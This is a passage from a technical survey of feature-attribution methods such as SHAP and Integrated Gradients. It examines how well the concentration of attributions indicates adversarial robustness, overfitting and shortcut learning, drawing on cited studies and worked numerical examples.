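Networks trained on photographs showed the same contrast. Lunk and colleagues used the Hoyer index, which is 0 for an even vector and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry. In a network that distinguished frogs from ships, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit raised the index of the gradients from 0.12 to 0.20. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, training against changes of limited Euclidean length altered accuracy on attacked images, but the index fell slightly as the limit increased. Robust training therefore doesn't always produce concentrated gradients. Models A and B are consistent with this, since the Euclidean norms of their weights are 1 and 1.05, so they are almost equally robust to changes of limited Euclidean length.

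The theorem applies to a training objective that matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses. It also concerns plain gradients, and Lunk and colleagues leave Integrated Gradients to future work.

For language models, whether adversarial training makes attributions more concentrated depends on how one measures concentration. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard and an adversarially trained language model using sparse autoencoder features, which are internal features rather than inputs. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, attribution was more concentrated by count in the adversarially trained model, where 276 features accounted for 90 percent of the total, compared with 343 in the standard model. But the adversarially trained model also had fewer active features,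 and the 276 made up 23.1 percent of them, compared with 21.3 percent for the 343 in the standard model, so its attribution was slightly more diffuse as a fraction of active features.

### Stable attributions and robust predictions

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, training for stable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training. If $L(x)$ is the loss on an example, then

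$$L(x) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x, x')\bigr\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta).$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')$ divides the difference in loss between $x$ and a nearby point $x'$ among the features. Minimising the left side favours models with low loss and stable attributions. The right side is the adversarial loss.

The two sides are equal because, in the worst case, every feature moves in the direction that raises the loss. All the attributions then have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to the full increase. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$. A typical "yes" example has a loss of 0 under model B. When all ten features fall by 0.4, the loss rises to 1.33, and each feature accounts for 0.133 of the rise. Both sides of the equation equal 1.33 for model B and 0.4 for model A.

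This notion of stability involves the true label and attributes a change in the loss. Researchers usually check instead whether the attributions for a prediction stay similar when the input changes slightly. In a linear model, the two notions are closely related. If each feature moves by $\varepsilon$, its marginal SHAP value changes by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The total absolute change is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which equals the largest possible drop in the score. This total does not measure concentration, since models A and C have the same profile but their attributions shift by totals of 0.4 and 1.33.

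In deep networks, the results depend on how one measures stability. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps more stable when they added random noise to the images. But Relative Output Stability, where lower is better, got worse on all three datasets for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Gradients, it rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 5.56 to 5.60 on ImageNette.

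Relative Output Stability divides the change in the attributions by the change in the network's outputs. Adversarial training is meant to make the outputs change less, so the ratio can rise even if the attributions are no less stable. The result is therefore weaker evidence of unstable explanations than it appears. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered the Fashion-MNIST figure to 8.56 and left the Gini index almost unchanged at 0.82, which suggests that attributions can become more stable without becoming more concentrated.

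### Even profiles in malware detectors

Melis and colleagues considered changes to a small number of features. Their Android malware detectors used more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests permission to send text messages. They used two datasets. Drebin contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract contained 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016.

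They trained five classifiers on each dataset. For each classifier, they correlated how even each malicious app's attributions were with how well the classifier still detected the app after sparse changes. The table shows Spearman correlations for the $E_1$ evenness measure with Integrated Gradients. An SVM, or support vector machine, is trained to separate two classes by a wide margin.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
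|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Linear SVM with capped weights | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |

All ten correlations are positive, but every one is lower on the newer dataset. For ridge regression on Tesseract, the correlation was only 0.08 with the norm ratio as the measure of evenness. The paper reports that all the Tesseract correlations for this method are significant at the 1 percent level, but its table gives weaker significance for several, including this one.

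The dual-norm argument doesn't explain these correlations for the four linear classifiers, because each correlation compares different apps under the same classifier, so the weights are the same for every app. The apps probably differ most in how far their scores lie above the detection threshold. An app with many suspicious features is likely to have both a high score and an even profile, and it takes more changes to bring a high score below the threshold. If that is the explanation, evenness is a proxy for the score, and the score is easier to calculate.

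The argument does apply when we compare different classifiers. Capping the weights of the linear SVM limits how much any one feature can change the score. The capped SVM detected slightly fewer unaltered malicious apps than the other classifiers, but was particularly robust to sparse changes on both datasets. Robustness can still increase much less than evenness. In the earlier comparison of the nonlinear and capped SVMs, the app's norm ratio doubled, but the smallest number of changed features that led to a misclassification rose only from 31 to 39.

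Plain gradients did not predict robustness reliably. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights, so its evenness is the same for every app and can't correlate with robustness. For the nonlinear SVM, the Pearson correlation between $E_1$ and robustness was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, where apps with more even gradients were less robust. This fits the explanation based on scores, because a gradient measures how quickly the score changes but not how far the score is from the threshold.

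Melis and colleagues limit their claim to sparse changes in yes-or-no features and say that continuous features would need a different measure. Their results support spreading weight over many features in that setting but give no reason to expect an image classifier with evenly spread attributions to withstand small changes to every pixel.

### What remains in nonlinear models

We can recover a linear model's weights from its attributions whenever the features differ from their means, but this isn't possible in general for a nonlinear model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes to a given input.

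Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which earlier sections called efficiency. The other is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can take values on both sides of the small interval under study, and at least some background data fall outside that interval. If the background is the training data, a single suitable example is enough.
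- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the interval and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. In the simplest case, with one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(x)$ minus the average output on the background data. The behaviour near $x$ fixes $f(x)$ but not the outputs further away, which can be adjusted to produce any attribution.

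For example, take a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 1$, and consider three functions that all equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- One rises steadily, so that $f(x) = x$.
- One rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays flat.
- One rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with a slope of −1.

The attribution is 1 in all three cases. If $x$ increases from 1 to 1.1, the outputs become 1.1, 1 and 0.9.

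Now suppose someone wants to use attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising a falling output, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising a rising one. The theorem states that, for any decision rule based on the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, with both at 50 percent, reaches this limit. The same limit applies to detecting whether the model responds at all to a small change in the feature.

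A profile's concentration therefore doesn't determine robustness to small changes. A model that adds up ten functions, each flat near the input, can have a perfectly even profile and be unaffected by small changes. A model with one feature and a very steep slope near the input has a concentrated profile and is fragile, as does the 100-by-100 checkerboard from the previous section. If the flat and steep functions are swapped, the model with the even profile is the fragile one. Developers can also deliberately build models whose SHAP values mislead people about what the models rely on.

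The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, if the background average of $X^n$ is between one half and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the background data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

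They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They checked whether the original attributions could predict the direction of the network's response and whether that response would be unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

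The test of direction is harsher than it needs to be. It treats an attribution above some threshold as a prediction that the output rises with the feature, regardless of whether the feature is above or below its mean. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x$ with a mean of 0, the SHAP value is negative whenever $x$ is negative, although the output always rises with $x$. SHAP would look unreliable on this test, even though dividing the attribution by $x$ gives the exact slope. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if the baseline is each feature's minimum, because no feature can then be below its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this baseline generally did better than the mean. The theorem doesn't share the test's weakness, because it covers every way of interpreting the attributions.

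The plain gradient shows whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not guarantee this, however small the change. The gradient can fail for larger changes, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply a short distance away.

### Querying the model directly

The alternative is to change the inputs and observe the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for a model whose output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature. To check whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ of the input, they evaluate the model at $n$ random points in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

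$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

The fraction depends on the slope limit $L$, because the output can't rise by $\varepsilon$ and return within a distance shorter than $2\varepsilon/L$. If $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.4, and five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92 percent. If $L$ were 10, reaching 90 percent would take 57 evaluations.

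Testing changes to several features together takes many more model evaluations. For ten features with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity of over 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is often feasible for a tabular model. Their SHAP calculations combined 500 feature subsets with 100 background examples, which can require up to 50,000 evaluations for one prediction. But the number of evaluations needed to test joint changes grows exponentially with the number of features, so random sampling isn't practical for finding harmful changes to a whole image.

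Researchers usually use the model's gradient to search for harmful changes to images, as Bhusal and colleagues did to measure accuracy on altered images. Such a search can miss the worst change, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under that change. It still measures the model's response to a stated kind of change, which a profile doesn't. Attributions can help decide which features to test first in a model with many columns, provided that the test also includes features with small attributions. In the example of $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$, the feature with zero attribution could change the prediction most easily.

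## Concentration and overfitting

The usual evidence of overfitting is a large generalisation gap. That gap depends on the examples' true labels, but SHAP values of a model's output do not.

### The argument from labels

If $\ell$ is the loss on one prediction, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\bigr).$$

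The label $y$ appears in both terms.

Suppose a hospital's model correctly classifies all 1,000 patients in its training data and is then applied to the records of 1,000 new patients. If every new patient's outcome matches the model's prediction, accuracy on the new patients is 100 percent and there is no gap between training and test accuracy. If the outcomes are instead coin flips, test accuracy is about 50 percent and the gap is about 50 points. The model and the records are the same in both cases, so every patient's attributions are also the same, as is any index of their concentration. No rule based only on the attributions can therefore distinguish the two cases, even if the attributions are perfectly faithful.

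### What training might leave behind

A critic could reply that the training labels helped to determine the model, so models that learned accidental patterns in the training data may tend to have different attribution profiles from models that learned real ones. The argument from labels shows that a profile can't guarantee whether a model has overfit, but profiles and overfitting could still be correlated across many models.

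Linear regression shows why such a correlation would be hard to interpret. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared errors are then

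$$\text{training: } \sigma^2\Bigl(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Bigr), \qquad \text{new data: } \sigma^2\Bigl(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\Bigr).$$

The formulas for expected training and test error don't contain the true weights. With 100 examples, 50 features and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.5 and the expected test error is 2.02. The gap of 1.52 is the same whether one feature has a true weight of 10 and the rest have zero weight, or all 50 have a weight of 1.41. But the leading feature gets about 64 percent of the marginal SHAP profile in the first case and only 2 to 3 percent in the second.

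Concentration correlates with the gap when the number of features varies. A model given only the one real feature has a fully concentrated profile and a gap of 0.02. Adding 49 useless features lowers the real feature's share to 64 percent and raises the gap to 1.52. But the number of features explains the whole relationship, and the researcher already knows that number.

A researcher could test whether concentration adds any information by training many models on many datasets, varying the sample size, label noise and complexity penalties. The researcher would explain all the models with the same settings and measure their gaps on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training). Concentration would need to improve on predictions of the gap based only on sample size, number of features, type of model and training error, when tested on datasets left out of the analysis. Even then, it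 would be useful mainly to people without held-out data, since everyone else can measure the gap directly.

### Four cases

Both concentrated and diffuse profiles can belong to models that generalise and to models that overfit:

| Profile | Generalises | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | One true cause | A nearly unique record identifier |
| Diffuse | Many weak real signals | Fitted noise features |

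Attribution can be concentrated on one feature because that feature is a true cause. For example, if a safety switch stops a pump above 90 °C, a decision tree that learns this threshold has all its attribution on temperature and predicts new stoppages about as well as old ones.

A deep tree can also memorise patient numbers. If it splits on the number until every training patient has a separate leaf, it makes no training errors and the number gets all the attribution. For a new patient, the tree predicts the outcome of a training patient with a nearby number, which is useless if the numbers are unrelated to the outcome. The source gene in González's neoantigen data was similar to a patient number.

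Many weak signals can be reliable together. Suppose each of 101 symptoms independently agrees with a diagnosis 60 percent of the time, and a model counts them and predicts by majority. The model is right about 98 percent of the time, and it is as accurate on new patients as on old ones because it has no weights to fit. If each symptom is present in half of the background data, the count has an effective number of 101 features.

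A least-squares model trained to predict a random outcome for 100 patients from 50 columns of random numbers can fit only noise. On average, it explains half of the variation in the training data, but its squared error on new patients is about twice that of predicting the average outcome for everyone. Its effective number of features is about 38 out of 50.

### Sparse models and benign overfitting

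The best case for concentration comes from sparse regression, which uses methods such as the lasso to fit models with few nonzero weights. Suppose an outcome depends on only $s$ of $d$ features, and the features are not too strongly correlated. The lasso's error beyond the unavoidable noise is then roughly proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{s\log d}{n}.$$

The lasso's error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of available features, so the lasso can search thousands of columns and still generalise from a few hundred examples. But this requires the outcome to depend on only a few features. A model restricted to five of the 101 symptoms would be right only 68 percent of the time.

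Searching many columns can also cause overfitting. With 50 examples and 1,000 columns of random numbers, the column most correlated with the outcome typically has a correlation of about 0.46. A model that uses only this column has the most concentrated attribution profile possible. The model explains about a fifth of the variation in the training data and none in new data.

A diffuse profile can be misleading in the other direction. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied linear models with more features than examples, which can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Of all the weights that achieve this, they analysed those with the smallest Euclidean norm. They proved that such a model can still predict new data almost as well as possible if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. Up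 to constants, fitting the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

to the expected error on new data. Here $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the different directions, from largest to smallest, and $k$ is roughly the number of strong directions. $R_k$ is an effective number of weak directions, and equals their actual number if their variances are equal.

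Suppose there are 100 examples, one feature with variance 1, and 10,000 features with variance 0.0001 each. Fitting the noise adds about $1/100 + 100/10{,}000$, or 2 percent of the noise variance, to the test error. If the strong feature has a true weight of $3\sigma$ and the others have true weights of zero, the strong feature gets only about 27 percent of the SHAP profile, and the effective number of features is about 1,200. The weak features get the rest because the profile adds up the absolute values of their attributions, which largely cancel in each prediction.

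The diffuse profile in this example comes from fitted noise, and the generalisation gap is large because the training error is zero. Yet no other model could predict new cases much better. A large gap therefore doesn't always mean poor predictions, and studies should report error on new data alongside it.

### Attributing the loss

Researchers can find which features help on new data by using the labels to compute a loss in the value function, as Lundberg and colleagues did with TreeSHAP for their surgery model. For a classifier, the loss is often log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class.

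Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in 2020 to attribute the loss over a whole dataset. Its value function is the reduction in average loss from knowing the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

where $f_S$ is the model's average output when only those features are known. A feature that makes predictions worse can get a negative score.

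Take a model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, with independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, also with variance 1. In the training data, $x_2$ happens to match the noise exactly, but in new data it is unrelated to the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the results are:

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output profile, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
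| Average loss | 0 | 2 |
| Loss reduction from $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Loss reduction from $x_2$ | 1 | −1 |

The output profile is the same for both datasets and gives the two features equal importance. The loss attributions for the two features are also equal on the training data, but on new data they show that $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. Subtracting the new-data scores from the training scores gives 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which add up to the generalisation gap of 2. This subtraction divides the gap among the features whenever the loss with no features known is the same in both datasets.

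*Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (Pelegrina and Siraj, 2022) attributes AUC to the features instead. Its value function is the AUC of a model trained only on the features in $S$, minus the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the full model has an AUC of 0.95, the attributions sum to 0.45. The paper uses AUC as its measure of robustness, which AUC captures only in part: it measures how well a model ranks cases, and it reflects performance on changed inputs only if the test data contain such changes. The method also trains a separate model for every non-empty subset of features (1,023 models for 10 features), so, like ROAR, it does not describe any one trained model.

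### Inflated scores in tree ensembles

Useless features often get noticeable SHAP scores in tree ensembles. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary passenger number. The passenger number received a substantial share of the SHAP importance.

Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the data, called its in-bag examples, so the remaining out-of-bag examples can serve as held-out data. Loecher found that computing SHAP values separately for the out-of-bag examples did not solve the problem, but that multiplying each value by the passenger's label before averaging did.

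For the tree that memorised patient numbers, moving to held-out data breaks the link between the attributions and the outcomes without making the attributions any smaller. If half the patients died and the tree predicts the probability of death, the patient number has a SHAP value of 0.5 or −0.5 for every patient, old or new, so its mean absolute value is 0.5 on both training and held-out data. The average product of the SHAP value and the label (1 for death, 0 for survival) is 0.25 on the training data, where the attributions match the outcomes, but about 0 on new patients, where they do not.

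Loecher also ran a simulation with 1,000 examples and 50 features, in which the first feature had 2 possible values, the next had 3, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the outcome. He scored each importance measure by AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random relevant feature above a random irrelevant one.

| Importance measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.10 |
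| SHAP, in-bag examples | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all examples | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag examples | 0.73 |
| Corrected Gini importance, in-bag and out-of-bag | 0.92 |

Gini importance, the default in most random forest software, measures how much a feature's splits separate the classes in the training data. Features with many values can be split in more places, so they have more chances to fit noise. This simulation is a severe test of Gini importance because all the relevant features are among those with the fewest values.

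Gini importance did badly despite using labels, because the same labels had determined the splits. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) cites a finding by Sutera and colleagues that SAGE behaves much like Gini importance on tree-based models. Attributing the loss therefore does not protect against overfitting if researchers compute the attributions on the training data.

SHAP's missingness property concerns features missing from the input, not features unrelated to the outcome. Loecher misreads it when arguing that SHAP violates the property by giving useless features nonzero scores. If a forest splits on passenger number, its predictions depend on that number, and a faithful method should show that dependence.

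Loecher's 2023 paper proposes a way to shrink such scores. It splits the data in half, trains a forest on each half, and computes SHAP values for the same examples with both forests. If a feature is informative, its values from the two forests should agree. In a simulation with 240 examples and one informative feature out of five, SHAP values from the forest trained on the examples explained 91 percent of the variation in the other forest's values for the informative feature, but at most 5 percent for each of the others. Loecher fits a regression between the two sets of values for each feature and multiplies the feature's original SHAP values by the slope.

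For one Titanic passenger, shrinking the attributions reduced the passenger number's score from the second largest to a tiny one, and rescaling kept the sum of the scores equal to the prediction. The shrunk scores better indicate which features matter for survival, but they describe the forest less accurately because it did use the passenger number.

The agreement between the forests is one of the statistical traces of training. It does not conflict with the argument from labels, because training the forests used the labels of both halves. It is also unrelated to concentration, since the forests can agree closely on one feature or on a hundred.

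*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found in simulations that SHAP's bias towards noisy features increased with tree depth. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) found that a related importance measure, MDI+, was biased when computed on in-bag examples, but that using leave-one-out predictions overcame the bias.

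Overfitting can also make a real feature look less important than it is. *Feature Importance* (2023) simulated an outcome that depended on one feature with a weight of 5 and on 20 others with a weight of −2 each. When it estimated the first feature's importance by leaving that feature out, standard random forests gave estimates that were too low, which a correction that only shrinks scores would not fix. The error grew as the features became more correlated, and the paper attributes it to overfitting.

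Zhu and colleagues also apply their intervals for tree attributions to uninformative features. A tree that fits noise often ends in small leaves, which widen the intervals, so wide intervals are a useful warning of overfitting. But a rare disease with a real effect can also produce small leaves.

### Comparing training and held-out data

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem for environmental researchers in *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*. They train a model on a small dataset with added noise variables. The model performs worse on new data than on its training data, and the noise variables have non-negligible SHAP importance. Yan and colleagues correctly explain that SHAP values reflect how the model uses the features, including any spurious patterns it has learned.

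One recommended check for overfitting is to compare feature importance between the training and test sets. With SHAP values of the model's output, whether this check works depends on how the model represents a feature. Suppose a model has memorised training patients by their patient numbers. If it is a linear model with a separate column for each number, a new patient has no column, so the number's attribution will usually be much smaller than for a training patient, and the comparison reveals the memorisation. If it is a tree that treats the number as a quantity, a new patient falls into an existing leaf and gets an attribution just as large, so the comparison misses it. Comparing attributions of the loss instead would reveal the memorisation in both models.

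In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) computed TreeSHAP only on held-out observations, so that importance "is not inflated by in-sample fitting". They used data from a wearable ring and daily self-reports to detect periods of elevated mood in 43 people. They extracted 252 features and, in each split, put all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set.

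Held-out SHAP does not guarantee that a feature helps the model on unseen data, as the Titanic results show. Halabi and colleagues also measured permutation importance on held-out data, by shuffling each feature and recording how much performance fell. Unlike SHAP, this method uses the labels, so it is stronger evidence that a feature helped the model on people it had not seen. It also correctly showed that the Titanic passenger numbers were unimportant. It can still understate the importance of a feature that overlaps with others, since shuffling one leaves the rest intact.

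### Overfitted components

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has used Shapley values to divide overfitting among parts of a neural network's internal representation instead of its inputs. In *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) train networks of increasing depth to reproduce the activations in one layer of the original network. They classify the part of the activations that a deeper network reproduces and a shallower one does not as a component of higher complexity.

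The components then become the players in a Shapley calculation. Ren and colleagues compute each component's contribution $\varphi^{\text{train}}$ to reducing the training loss, and its contribution $\varphi^{\text{overfit}}$ to the difference between the test loss and the training loss. Their measure of overfitting is

$$\alpha_{\text{overfit}} = \frac{\varphi^{\text{overfit}}}{\varphi^{\text{train}}}.$$

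For example, if a component lowers the training loss by 0.5 and the test loss by 0.3, it widens the gap by 0.2 and scores 0.4. A component that lowered both losses equally would score 0.

This measure uses test labels, so it can detect overfitting, which a SHAP profile of the output cannot do. Ren and colleagues applied it to image networks trained on different amounts of data. Simple components were usually more overfitted when the networks had few training examples. Complex components showed no clear pattern, possibly because they did little to reduce the loss. The ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the results do not establish that complex components overfit more.

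Ren and colleagues also studied many networks, but used component complexity as the predictor instead of the concentration of input attributions. They took 25 networks trained on between 200 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how much of the variation in each network's activations lay at each of four levels of complexity. They split each level into a reliable part, which two reference networks shared, and an unreliable remainder. A linear regression on these eight numbers, fitted to 20 networks, predicted the accuracy of the other five with an average error of 2.7 percentage points. The accuracies ranged from 29 to 73 percent.

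This shows that a network's internal structure can carry statistical information about its performance, as the critic of the label argument would expect. But the training sets differed in size by a factor of 25, and Ren and colleagues did not report how well sample size alone would have predicted accuracy. The two reference networks were also trained on all of CIFAR-10, so the reliable part partly measures resemblance to networks trained on many more labels. On two other datasets, they fitted the eight-number regression to only 11 networks, which gives little data for estimating the weights. The regressions also predicted test accuracy and test loss, not the generalisation gap.

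### High-order interactions

Zhang's group has also studied interactions between inputs. The formula given earlier for an interaction between two features extends to any set $S$:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The order of the interaction is the number of features in $S$. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), a later paper from the group, argues that low-order interactions generalise better than high-order ones.

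This has a plausible statistical explanation. Suppose a model has a special rule for cases in which several independent yes-or-no features are all "yes", and each feature is "yes" half the time. In 1,000 training examples, about 250 will match a rule with two features, but only about one will match a rule with ten. The ten-feature rule is therefore more likely to reflect a coincidence in the training data.

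Interaction order still does not measure overfitting. The least-squares model fitted to 50 columns of random numbers has no interactions but has a large generalisation gap. Whether a product barcode is valid depends on a high-order interaction among its digits, because the last is a check digit calculated from all the others, yet a model that learns this rule will classify every new barcode correctly.

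SHAP profiles do not show the order of interactions. Because SHAP splits each interaction equally between its features, an interaction among ten features can give the same diffuse profile as ten separate effects. A researcher who suspects memorised combinations would have to compute the interactions directly and check whether they reduce the loss on held-out data.

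## Shortcuts and performance on different data

A model can have no generalisation gap and still fail at another hospital, because the gap is measured only on new data of the same kind as the training data. If a feature predicts an outcome only because of how one hospital collects its data, it will also predict the outcome for that hospital's new patients. Such a feature is a shortcut, and it harms performance only after a distribution shift, when the model is applied to data in which the feature no longer predicts the outcome.

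### Which features, not how many

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. X-rays show a shadow on the lung in 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others. The hospital also uses a portable scanner for 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia, who are often too weak to leave their beds, and for 10 percent of the others. One model predicts pneumonia if there is a shadow, and another predicts it if the scanner was portable.

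Both models are right for 90 percent of new patients at this hospital. With the hospital's patients as background data, every prediction by either model has a single nonzero attribution, of 0.5 or −0.5, so the effective number of features is 1 for both. Suppose a second hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, and half of its patients have pneumonia, as at the first. The two models' attributions are still equally concentrated there, and the shadow model is still right for 90 percent of patients, but the scanner model predicts pneumonia for every patient and is right for only half.

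A diffuse profile would not necessarily have helped, because using many features protects a model only if they don't all fail at once. A model could average ten traces of the scanner, such as image contrast and lettering style, and all ten would change together at the second hospital.

The shadow is the safer feature because the disease produces it, but causal relationships can change too. In the surgery model from the first section, the record of atrial fibrillation became misleading when new technology changed how long the procedures took. To judge whether a feature will stay reliable when the data shifts, a person has to know where it comes from and what is likely to change.

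### Shortcuts that attributions helped expose

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses. The researchers explained the predictions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

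The deep network's attributions fell on the horse and rider. For some images, the Fisher vector model's attributions fell mainly on the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's prediction became much weaker, while the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

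They could establish this by editing the images, so they did not need external test data. They had to know that a source tag has nothing to do with horses, and they had to search the dataset to find that the tags appeared distinctively on horse pictures. The ordinary test score had not revealed the problem, presumably because the test pictures had the same tags.

Inspecting attribution maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. The Fisher vector model's maps for horses fell into four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles. Averaging the maps would have blended these patterns.

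Grouping the maps also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

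In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. Their 408 positive chest X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

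In this case, external data revealed the problem first. The network did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

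Saliency maps suggested what the network was using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows and laterality markers (the letters that show the patient's left or right side). Recognising these as shortcuts required knowing how radiologists diagnose COVID-19 and how the two sources differed. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected directions, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

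An external test can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the training data and the Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained on the external test may have come from positioning. This is a good reason to use attributions even when a model passes such a test.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset without explaining a particular diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier separates the positive from the negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.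 This method shows which shortcuts a dataset contains, but not whether a given model uses them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

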